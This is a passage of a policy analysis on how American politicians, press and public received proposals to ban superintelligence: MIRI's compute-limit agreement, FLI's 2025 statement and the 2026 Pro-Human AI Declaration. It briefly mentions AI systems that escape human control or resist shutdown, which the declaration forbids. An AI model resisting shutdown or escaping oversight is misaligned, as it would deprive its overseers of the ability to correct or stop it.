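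The agreement has no end date, but its prohibition is conditional. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders could lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment (making AI models reliably pursue the goals people intend) and agreed on which methods worked. They expect this could take decades.

### DeepSeek-V3 against the limits

The agreement's limits would prevent anyone from training another model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025. Its developers used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, three times the maximum. People could keep using the existing model and could train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the original amount, but they would need the inspectors' approval for any further training above 10²² FLOP.

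Someone might try to repeat the DeepSeek-V3 training run in secret on 16 H100s, the largest group the agreement leaves unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that, under optimistic assumptions, those chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, the run would take about six years.

The same figures show why the agreement restricts research. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the 10²⁴ FLOP limit after one year. After a little more than five years, it would take only 10²² FLOP, which a developer could run on 16 chips in a week without approval.

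American models would be further over the limit. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the agreement from May 2026, notes that GPT-4 was the first of about 30 models known by 2025 to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. FLI's 2023 letter asked for a pause on models larger than GPT-4, whereas MIRI's agreement would forbid anything above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues defend taking the industry backwards by pointing to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap ships they had already built.

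### How the left and the right received the book

The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025). Its endorsers included the television host Whoopi Goldberg and the writer Matthew Yglesias, both left of centre, and Steve Bannon on the right. MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), written three months before the book came out, says its author had expected far fewer people to endorse such a blunt title than privately took the threat seriously, but now thought the gap might be much smaller.

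Former officials from both parties' administrations also praised the book. They included Jon Wolfsthal, who advised Barack Obama on nuclear security, and Suzanne Spaulding, who worked on cybersecurity in the same administration. Ben Bernanke, who first became chairman of the Federal Reserve under George W. Bush, praised it too, as did Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center during Trump's first term.

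Several of the full blurbs on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website praise the book without supporting a ban. Spaulding wrote that readers need not agree with the book's "prediction or prescriptions" to find it thought-provoking. Shanahan doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction, though he thought the authors' proposals deserved "serious consideration". The actor Patton Oswalt recommended the book but said it was "too late to stop" AI, the opposite of the book's conclusion. Wolfsthal came closer to the authors' position, calling for governments to act collectively against the race to superintelligence. The actor Mark Ruffalo, a well-known supporter of progressive causes, called the book a "fire alarm" but did not mention a treaty.

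Reviews did not divide neatly by politics, and some of the harshest came from the left. In the New Statesman, a British left-wing magazine, Gareth Watkins wrote that this was "not a serious book". Adam Becker in The Atlantic found it tendentious and short on scientific evidence, and Stephen Marche in The New York Times compared it to a Scientology manual. The Guardian, also on the left, made it book of the day, and its reviewer thought anyone who cared about the future should read the arguments. On the right, Paul Wood in The Spectator called it important and wanted governments to "pull the plug on superintelligence". Tom Whipple of the conservative-leaning Times of London found it compelling and hoped it was wrong.

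These few reviews suggest a slightly warmer reception on the right than on the left, the opposite of what one would expect if conservatives saw a ban as a Democratic cause. But the two favourable conservative reviews were by British journalists, so they are weak evidence about Republican opinion. The hostile reviewers mostly attacked the quality of the argument and the writing. One objection, Jacob Aron's in New Scientist, did resemble a left-wing priority, since he thought people would do better to work on real problems such as climate change.

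The authors sought audiences on both the left and the right. Within a few days of publication they had appeared on CNN, ABC News Live and Bannon's programme, War Room. They also gave interviews to Ezra Klein, a liberal columnist at The New York Times, and to Breaking Points, a show with one host from the left and one from the right. MIRI counted millions of views for these interviews and thought people were more receptive when they heard about the danger from sources they already trusted. If so, the War Room appearance may have made conservatives more receptive, because they heard the argument from someone on their own side before any Democratic leader had taken it up.

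The book's effect on politicians is harder to judge. MIRI said "various U.S. Members of Congress" had told it that the book influenced their thinking, but it gave no names or parties. It also acknowledged that this influence might not lead to action.

### Who responded to the agreement

The agreement's known audience was smaller and more specialised. In December 2025, MIRI reported that some people in governments and think tanks had called its governance team's work "top-of-its-class", again without naming them. In late November, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the agreement, spoke on verification to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. These invitations show that officials wanted to hear from MIRI, but they are not endorsements of the agreement.

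Some policy analysts took up the basic idea before the November text existed. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed how the United States, China and other countries could jointly stop superintelligence. Another early response came from Shanahan, who has experience of military AI. His blurb was more favourable to the proposals than to the prediction behind them.

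MIRI's account mentions no government that had responded to the agreement and no legislator who had endorsed or attacked it. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they set out steps the two could take first, such as hotlines between officials and advance notice of large training runs.

### Objections and MIRI's replies

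Scher and colleagues answer objections they expected from readers, so many of MIRI's replies are not aimed at any particular critic or party. Politicians and journalists have raised some of the same objections to a ban in general, which roughly shows where those objections come from politically.

Doubts about enforcement come from all sides. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher with no party affiliation, called a moratorium unenforceable. In Wired, the technology journalist Steven Levy found the book's remedies even less plausible than its account of how AI would kill everyone.

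MIRI replies that AI chips are expensive physical objects made in very few factories. Sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find, although the agreement's threshold is 16. The research ban is even harder to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI without attracting attention. Scher called verification of the ban one of the plan's "weak points". MIRI's reply is convincing for large projects but much less so for small ones, and that weakness will matter more if training becomes cheaper.

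The objection that a ban would help China is more closely associated with the American right, since Republicans in Congress talk the most about keeping pace with China. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead" and agree that the United States should not stop alone, because they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They would bind China to the same limits and let American inspectors check. They add that a lead is worthless if superintelligence kills whoever builds it. Much of the disagreement is about that last claim. Someone who thinks the United States could control a superintelligence will see the agreement as giving away a decisive advantage, however well the inspections work.

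Fear of world government also seems to come mainly from the right. The best-known example is Trump's later remark about a "globalist scheme", in the dispute over the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026. The September 2025 draft was more open to this charge than the November agreement, which has no UN-style agency and leaves much of the monitoring to national governments. But the change creates a different problem, because other countries would have to accept rules that only the United States and China could amend. Critics of ControlAI's plan had already objected to permanent vetoes for the major powers, and MIRI's agreement concentrates power in fewer countries.

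Governments might also misuse the power to monitor computers and researchers, which could trouble civil libertarians in either party. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the alternative worse, because without a ban, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" at a private company might control superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers and transparency rules as safeguards, and leave the details to governments.

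One objection to the agreement is that its provision for military strikes could start a war. Yudkowsky drew the same criticism in 2023, when he wrote in TIME that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. MIRI argues that states which understood the danger might attack even without the agreement, and that the agreement makes this less likely by giving them inspections, deadlines for resolving disputes and milder penalties to use first. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

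Those precedents show that states do use force to stop dangerous technology, but not that they can do so safely against a major power. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression, but a country outside the agreement would not be bound by that promise and might have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues also mention North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. The threat of force would probably deter a small country or a company, but the agreement offers little protection from escalation with Russia, or with China if it withdrew.

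MIRI concedes the most on research freedom. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and defend them only as necessary, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on compute ineffective. They cite a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it. Courts have not settled whether that law is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have decided the question. A ban on publishing AI research would face the same constitutional challenge. This objection does not clearly belong to either party and could appeal to both universities and opponents of regulation.

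### Attacked or merely noticed less

The agreement contains better material for a political attack than any other proposal from 2024 or 2025. An opponent could truthfully tell American voters that it would let Chinese inspectors veto American training runs, ban some scientific research and authorise air strikes on data centres. If detail alone provoked partisan backlash, this agreement should have done so.

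The limited evidence suggests that few people outside the field noticed the agreement. MIRI's December 2025 report mentions journalists who dismissed the book, but it describes no attack on the agreement from either party. That report was a fundraising appeal and came out only weeks after the agreement, so it could easily have missed or omitted hostile responses. Six months later, however, MIRI's *Summary* answered only one "common objection", which was that governments lacked the political will to act. Someone who raises that objection may well think the agreement is desirable.

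The book drew far more public criticism than the agreement, even though its proposals were less specific. The book had a famous title, its publisher promoted it, and its authors appeared on television, while the agreement was a technical report of more than fifty pages. Legislators also had no reason to take sides on the agreement, because nobody had asked them to vote for it.

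## The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, five weeks after MIRI's book came out. In a single thirty-word sentence, its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last at least until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement reached a much larger audience than ControlAI's plan or MIRI's agreement, so its reception is better evidence of whether such a demand divides the parties.

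The blogger thezvi reproduces the statement's short preamble in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. In it, FLI welcomes AI tools that may bring health and prosperity, then points out that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. FLI lists the worries this raises: people becoming economically obsolete and powerless, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, risks to national security, and possibly human extinction. FLI said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

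### The two conditions

The statement calls for a conditional prohibition, and both conditions must be met before it can be lifted. The phrase "not lifted before" sets only the earliest point at which the ban could end. No signatory has promised to lift it then, so someone who wants a permanent ban could sign without contradiction.

The scientific condition is harder to meet than it looks, because scientists would have to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely. That is a prediction about how companies and governments will behave as well as a judgement about research. The sentence doesn't specify which scientists count or how many can dissent from a broad consensus.

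Neither ControlAI's plan nor MIRI's agreement includes the public condition. Both would let governments lift the ban once researchers knew how to control superintelligence, whereas under FLI's wording the public could still refuse. FLI doesn't specify whether it means the American public or the world's, or whether a poll, an election or a referendum would show consent. But the condition makes the statement easier to sign for people who don't expect extinction, such as a worker worried about jobs or a believer who thinks machines should not replace people. Aguirre put the point in populist terms, saying "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," in FLI's press release for the launch, which its website now carries as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

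Some critics thought nobody could ever meet the conditions. A commenter under thezvi's post doubted that any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had met them, and expected them to hold AI back "more or less forever". Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said he would have kept quiet if FLI had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. He objected to a ban that lasts until someone proves superintelligence safe, because he didn't see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he had assumed that FLI added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball.

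### What the sentence leaves out

Unlike the ControlAI and MIRI proposals, FLI's one-sentence statement does not specify what a regulator would measure, who would enforce the ban or what would happen to anyone who broke it.

In the preamble, superintelligence roughly means AI that is far better than every human at "essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release sets the lower threshold of "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A model that narrowly beat every person at 60% of cognitive tasks would be superintelligent by the release's definition but not by the preamble's. Some journalists used the term even more loosely. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* treats superintelligence and AGI as the same thing, although Aguirre's essay distinguishes them.

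These gaps had a political benefit. MIRI's agreement gave opponents Chinese inspectors, research bans and air strikes to attack, and FLI's sentence contains nothing of the kind. It also left signatories free to supply their own idea of a ban, and their ideas varied widely:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.
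- thezvi, who also signed, understood it as a narrow rule that nobody may do something with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence under anything like present conditions.
- Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called smarter-than-human machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary".

Russell described safety standards, while Moore's reasoning would support a permanent ban. Nate Soares of MIRI would have written a different statement, but he signed because he didn't want a small difference to get in the way.

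The signatories' reasons varied as much as their interpretations of the statement. Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, wrote about human rights, inequality and protecting the planet. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that AI companies want to "groom our kids" and make money from advertising. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned of "power without moral restraint". Walter Kim, another evangelical leader, wanted "morally informed parameters" for a technology that could relieve suffering. Jon Wolfsthal, the former Obama adviser who had praised MIRI's book, thought developers must first know that such a technology cannot escape human control. Some of them would probably not have signed a longer text, since Robinson's concerns are familiar on the left and Moore's on the religious right.

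The signatures are still better evidence of support for a ban than those on ControlAI's British statement, which called only for binding regulation. Everyone who signed FLI's statement saw the word "prohibition". But Russell's comment shows that at least one prominent signatory took the word loosely, and the signatories might not all support the same bill.

### Who signed at launch

The best-known political and religious signatories came from both sides of American politics, and some came from outside it:

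| Signatory | Role | Political side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steve Bannon | Host of War Room, formerly Trump's chief strategist | Populist right |
| Glenn Beck | Talk radio host | Right |
| Johnnie Moore | Evangelical leader, early supporter and adviser of Trump | Religious right |
| Mike Mullen | Retired admiral, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Served Bush and Obama |
| Susan Rice | National security adviser to Obama, domestic policy director under Biden | Democrat |
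| Joe Crowley | Former member of Congress from New York | Democrat |
| Other former members of Congress | Retired legislators | Both parties |
| Paolo Benanti | Franciscan friar, the Pope's adviser on AI | Outside American politics |
| Mary Robinson | Former President of Ireland | Outside American politics |

Most of the other prominent signatories had no obvious party role. They included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, the musician will.i.am, Prince Harry, and Meghan, Duchess of Sussex.

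The right's best-known signatories were broadcasters and a religious leader, while the Democrats were former officials. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* singled out Moore as evidence that concern is strong among the religious right. (FLI funds Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.) Few of these people still had to win votes, but Bannon and Beck have large conservative audiences and could send a partisan cue, as could Rice. Merkley and Stecula's research on climate change suggests that Rice's endorsement might have put Republicans off, but Bannon's signature would have made it harder to use hers to portray the statement as a Democratic scheme.

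No serving member of Congress is known to have signed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, from the end of October, counts "seven former Members of Congress from both sides of the aisle" and mentions no current ones. The only doubtful case is Don Beyer, a Democratic representative from Virginia, whose remarks thezvi lists among "comments by signers". Beyer urged policymakers to consider the danger "raised by these leading thinkers", which sounds like praise from someone outside the group. FLI would also have had good reason to advertise a serving congressman's signature, so he probably did not sign. Even if he did, one Democrat would not make the support among serving members bipartisan.

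Legislators elsewhere were more willing to sign the statement. Several British and European parliamentarians did so, according to the Associated Press report *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025).

### Counting the signatures

Reports from the first day give very different signature totals because people were signing quickly. CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* reported more than 700. On the morning of the launch, Nolan (2025) counted more than 1,000 in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, and The Daily Beast later reported more than 2,000. By early evening, FLI was announcing more than 15,000.

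The number of signatures had passed 30,000 by 25 October, when Mindplex published *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025). FLI's 2023 pause letter took six months to reach about that number. In its newsletter at the end of October, FLI reported "almost 65,000" signatures, though the headline said "over 65,000". A list of open letters on FLI's website appears to give 134,015 by June 2026, so roughly half of those signatures came in the first ten days.

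These totals are of little use for comparing support by party, because anyone in the world could sign and FLI did not publish a breakdown by political allegiance. People could also sign through the petition group Eko. A forum user, plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, thought that Eko checked identities less carefully and that FLI added Eko's signatures to the total, but wasn't sure of either.

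The reported number of Nobel laureates among the signatories also rose, from five in FLI's press release to eight in its newsletter at the end of October, so three more had presumably signed by then. The press release names Beatrice Fihn, Frank Wilczek, John C. Mather and Daron Acemoğlu as laureates and lists Hinton, who won the physics prize in 2024, among the AI pioneers. Fihn is a borderline case because the 2017 Peace Prize went to the anti-nuclear campaign she led, not to her. The Center for AI Safety still reported five after the statement had passed 50,000 signatures, probably because it relied on the launch figure.

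### Recruiting the right

O'Brien describes the inclusion of the conservatives Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement while White House staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told O'Brien that earlier arguments about AI had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that criticism had gone mainstream. Tegmark also wrote to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers, though he didn't expect them to sign. He hoped to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the government stepped in.

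Neither O'Brien's report nor FLI's release explains how FLI approached Bannon and Beck. Bannon can't have needed much persuading, since he had already endorsed MIRI's book and had its authors on War Room.

The three best-known political signatories, Bannon, Beck and Rice, also did not explain at the launch why they had signed. FLI's release quotes eleven signatories from outside FLI, but none of these three. Dastin reports in *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* that Bannon and Beck did not immediately answer a request for comment from Reuters.

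Bannon's broadcasts and later interviews suggest he had at least two motives, distrust of the people building AI and fear of unemployment, neither of which requires a belief that AI could cause human extinction. In June 2025, Salon (2025) quoted him describing Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as "the four horsemen of the apocalypse" and warning that AI was approaching its "Big Bang" moment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that by May 2026 he had spent more than a year warning MAGA supporters that AI could destroy jobs.

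Beck's and Rice's reasons are much harder to establish, and their signatures alone don't show that they share FLI's views. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) similarly notes that the AI safety movement's new allies, who later joined Bannon and Beck in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

### How the press described it

Turning Point USA, the conservative youth organisation that Charlie Kirk co-founded, published a neutral account. It listed Rice and Mullen alongside Bannon and Beck, quoted the preamble's worries, including human extinction, and gave the results of the poll that FLI released with the statement. It quoted no critics. Nothing in the account suggested to conservative readers that a prominent Democrat's name was a reason for suspicion.

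Fox also covered the statement. FLI's newsletter shared a clip in which a speaker worried that the technology "could fly off the handle". At least one Fox segment was therefore sympathetic, but the clip is poor evidence of Fox's coverage as a whole, because FLI had reason to pick a favourable one.

On the left, The Daily Beast described the signatories as an "unlikely mix of royals, politicians, business leaders, and TV personalities" and did not treat Bannon's presence as a reason to dismiss the warning. Four months earlier, Salon, a progressive magazine, had presented fear of an AI apocalypse as a concern of "right-wingers". Many in the AI safety community had feared that the concern would be labeled left-wing instead.

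Mainstream and technology outlets mostly wrote about the unusual mix of signatories. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described public figures "across the ideological spectrum", and Gizmodo called them a "ragtag group". Reuters came closest to associating the statement with one side. Its headline began with "US right-wing media figures", and Dastin read Bannon's support as a sign of growing unease about AI among the populist right. But he also named Hinton, Bengio and Robinson, and did not describe the ban as a Republican cause.

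None of these outlets treated the statement as belonging to one party. However, early news stories tend to follow the press release, and the first sentence of FLI's release described a "politically diverse coalition." It was also unusual to see Bannon and Rice on the same list, which made their disagreements on other issues part of the story. Journalists might cover a bill differently because they could write about its sponsors and votes.

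### The White House and the AI companies

The Trump administration was hostile to the ideas behind the statement before it appeared. Transformer reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI, though not in response to FLI. A week before the launch, David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after one of its executives warned about the technology.

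Sriram Krishnan, an AI policy adviser, gave the clearest direct reaction from the White House when he endorsed Dean Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. thezvi thought this was inconsistent, because Krishnan had also said he didn't expect even AGI to arrive soon, in which case a ban on superintelligence would stop very little for years.

All three officials serve a Republican president, but their reported objections were to alarm about AI and to stopping it, not to Democrats. This was a dispute within the right rather than partisan backlash. Bannon was attacking an administration whose AI policy he disliked and in which people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts. In May 2026, Axios was still describing a vocal part of the MAGA base as at odds with the White House's hands-off approach.

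None of the best-known American AI executives signed. Dupré, in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*, lists Altman, Amodei, Musk and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman among the missing names, and finds Altman's silence striking. Altman and Amodei had both signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Musk had signed FLI's pause letter that March. FLI put their earlier warnings on the 2025 statement's website anyway, next to signatories' comments, including Altman's 2015 remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

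Tegmark was sympathetic to the executives, telling O'Brien that they were "stuck in this race to the bottom" and felt unable to stop while their competitors carried on. Some of their employees did sign, and FLI's newsletter mentions researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It also lists Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, as a signatory, though his best-known American counterparts did not sign.

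Before the statement came out, OpenAI had subpoenaed FLI as part of its court battle with Musk, an early supporter of the institute. FLI called this retaliation for criticising the company, while OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. The subpoena worsened relations between them, but it cannot have been a response to the statement.

### Dean Ball's case against a ban

Ball made the most detailed criticism, calling the statement "counterproductive and silly". He debated Tegmark on a podcast, which Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025) dates to 21 November. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* includes a transcript.

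Ball's first concern was that a ban needs a law, and a law has to define what it forbids. He imagined an AI that had solved the open problems of mathematics, reasoned about law and wrote code better than anyone, and sped up scientific research. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 and thought it might well be harmless, yet many definitions of superintelligence would cover it. He expected legislators to give up on a definition and pick a future model to ban, for example allowing GPT-6 but banning GPT-7 because it sounded too frightening.

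His objection about global authority follows from the scientific condition. Researchers can't establish that superintelligence is safe by speculation, so somebody would have to build at least large parts of it and test them in a confined setting. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that work, which would give it a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel", on developing the technology forbidden to everyone else. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes him calling this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", since governments already have armies and police. He also doubted that countries would cooperate enough for a ban to work.

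Tegmark answered that a law need not define superintelligence. Companies would instead have to show independent experts that a powerful model met safety standards, as drug companies do for the Food and Drug Administration. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He argued that a rule against medicines that leave babies without arms or legs would have been a poor response, because the next drug might damage their kidneys. Regulators instead require trials that measure all side effects. For AI, the law would specify unacceptable outcomes, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require each company to prove that its model would not cause them. Requirements would range from light for translation software to heavy for the most capable models.

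Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark agreed. But Tegmark expected that nobody could yet make a convincing safety case for superintelligence, so his licensing system would prohibit it in practice until somebody could. He thought waiting twenty years, the length of ControlAI's proposed ban, would be fine.

Ball was not reassured, arguing that a regulator with power over such a general technology would attract demands unrelated to catastrophe, such as a rule that AI must not eliminate jobs, and that threatened industries would use the regulator to block competition. He preferred lawsuits, targeted rules and technical standards that develop through experience. He conceded that lawsuits fail for the worst disasters, because a pandemic could cause far more damage than any company could pay for. When Tegmark asked whether his standards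 might arrive only after superintelligence did, Ball replied that they might. Their disagreement is therefore largely about how likely a catastrophe is. Ball put the chance of doom at 0.01%, although he later said he had made the number up on the spot.

Other signatories defended the vagueness. Tegmark pointed out that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that people can establish that they share a goal before working out specific plans. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are much easier to implement. The analogy works as a defence of signing a statement, but it is less useful to a legislator drafting a bill.

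The signatories had a weaker answer on global authority. An American regulator modelled on the FDA could not stop a laboratory in another country. Even the host of The Cognitive Revolution, who signed, admitted that a ban by one country alone would carry real competitive risks. Tristan Harris, a campaigner against harmful technology, replied that neither the United States nor China "wins" by building something it can't control. He noted that they had already agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. MIRI's agreement partly bears out Ball's fear, since it would set up a powerful joint authority, though to prevent superintelligence rather than build it. thezvi thought Ball had offered a false choice between a world government and building superintelligence as soon as possible.

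The disagreement did not follow party lines. Ball had served in a Republican White House but supported a California AI transparency law that a Democratic governor had signed weeks earlier. In a discussion of AI bills the same week as the statement, he warned against negative polarization, in which people adopt a position because they dislike those on the other side.

### Doubts about hype

Another objection was that superintelligence may be a fantasy that distracts from real harm. Dupré pointed out that FLI considers it achievable, although some experts doubt this or think it is a long way off. She added that existing AI is already disrupting education, spreading misinformation, producing sexual images of people without their consent and contributing to mental health crises. These harms are the usual subjects of AI ethics, a field with a left-wing reputation. But Dupré did not criticise the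 signatories' politics, and she credited them with showing that people of many ideologies agree the public should have a say.

O'Brien raised a related concern, that companies exaggerate what their products can do to help sell them. He cited an OpenAI researcher who had announced that ChatGPT had solved open mathematics problems, when it had only found existing solutions online. AI's progress in mathematics since then has made that example look dated. Tegmark replied at the time that many AI products were overhyped, but that the technology had advanced much faster over four years than most people predicted.

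Gordon-Levitt's comment suggests another reply, since he treated present harms as part of the same problem. He took big technology companies' talk of building superintelligence to mean AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from advertising. That is a loose use of the word, but it let someone worried about current products support a ban on superintelligence.

thezvi had a more direct answer to sceptics. If superintelligence is many years away, a reasonable ban on it would have almost no effect on AI development until then, so people who consider it hype have little to lose by agreeing. This depends on a narrow definition, however. Ball's worry was that legislators would write a broad one, and a broad ban could cost a great deal even if superintelligence never came.

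## The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026

FLI's October statement did not commit its signatories to any further work together. Over the next few months, FLI tried to build a lasting coalition from some of those signatories and a much larger set of groups outside AI safety. On 4 March 2026, it published the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration, backed by unions, religious bodies, parents' groups and conservative broadcasters. One of the declaration's 33 principles is a ban on superintelligence.

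### The New Orleans meeting

About 90 people met in a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in January 2026 to settle the declaration's text. Nguyen (2026) reports in The Verge article *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that guests did not know who else was coming until they walked in. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, pro-Trump commentators, and progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president in 2016. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but the event page, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives 26 to 28 January.

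Participants told Nguyen that Max Tegmark had invited them. Tegmark had been talking for months to Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, who missed the meeting but helped draft the document. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's War Room, had also attended a trial meeting in Manhattan.

FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017, by contrast, it had written its Asilomar AI Principles with more than 100 leading figures in technology, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed them. Emilia Javorsky, who runs FLI's Futures Program, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate such gatherings through their size and money. Aguirre's reason was more political, as he thought the US government had been the only body able to restrain the companies and was now backing them.

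Aguirre opened the meeting by asking for a finished declaration by the end of it, according to Marianna Richardson of the G20 Interfaith Forum. Participants then discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth and power or erode human dignity, and how it would affect freedom and privacy. Some wanted unions and community organisations to act as a counterweight to AI companies. Others worried about chatbots that imitate intimacy and about courts protecting chatbot output as free speech. Participants also described religious communities as trusted networks that felt unprepared for AI.

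Drafting began before the coalition gathered in New Orleans to ratify the text. Hardin (2026) mentions several earlier in-person workshops in FLI's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. Even the least popular principle won the approval of 94% of attendees, which would mean that only about five people objected to it. That is impressive for such a mixed group, but FLI had chosen the guests and could have used the workshops to remove anything likely to divide them.

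Weingarten saw the declaration as a way to coordinate political opponents. Her union could press lawmakers about child safety on its own, but she thought lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some allies from the other party joined in. FLI also backed the effort with an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

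### Where the ban sits

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) groups its principles into five parts:

| Part | Principles | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Superintelligence ban, off-switches, no self-replicating AI |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies, no bailouts, shared prosperity |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | No exploiting children's emotional attachment, testing chatbots for suicide risk, labels on AI content |
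| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI, free speech and religious practice, privacy |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Legal liability for developers, criminal penalties for some executives |

The ban is the third item in the first part, under the heading "No Superintelligence Race". It keeps both October conditions, scientific consensus and public buy-in, but FLI made two changes that weaken the wording slightly. Scientists now need only agree that superintelligence *can* be built safely and controllably, not that it *will* be. The declaration also prohibits development *until* the conditions are met, which suggests that development could then proceed, whereas the October wording allowed for a permanent ban.

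Other principles would restrict much of the same research without using the word "superintelligence". One, which resembles the rules in ControlAI's plan, forbids designing AI systems that can improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Another requires independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that might be hard to control. A government that adopted only these two principles could block some routes to superintelligence without defining it.

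On the Future of Life Institute's event page, signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, and the preamble is marked as the institute's own work. A teachers' union that signed because of the rules on children has accepted a text that contains a ban, but it has not promised to campaign for one. A signature on the declaration is therefore weaker evidence of support for a ban than a signature on the October statement, which demanded only that.

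### What each side brought

FLI held the meeting under the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. No public record shows who proposed each principle, so one can only match the text to the signatories' known concerns.

The left's concerns are clearest in the parts on power and accountability, which include demands for shared prosperity and corporate liability. The religious right's are clearest in the defence of "family, friendship, faith communities, and local connections" and in the protection of religious practice. Some principles combine the concerns of both. Opposing monopolies is a familiar progressive cause, but the declaration's reasons, that they "stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship", are ones a Republican could give. Child safety needed less reframing because parents' groups on both sides already wanted it.

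The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, attached a supplement with eight further policies. The institute wanted stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection, a say for workers in AI research, and protection of their civil rights. None of these is among the declaration's 33 principles, although neither Nguyen nor FLI lists anything that the drafters cut. The declaration asks for democratic support before AI transforms work, but gives workers no specific protection against losing their jobs.

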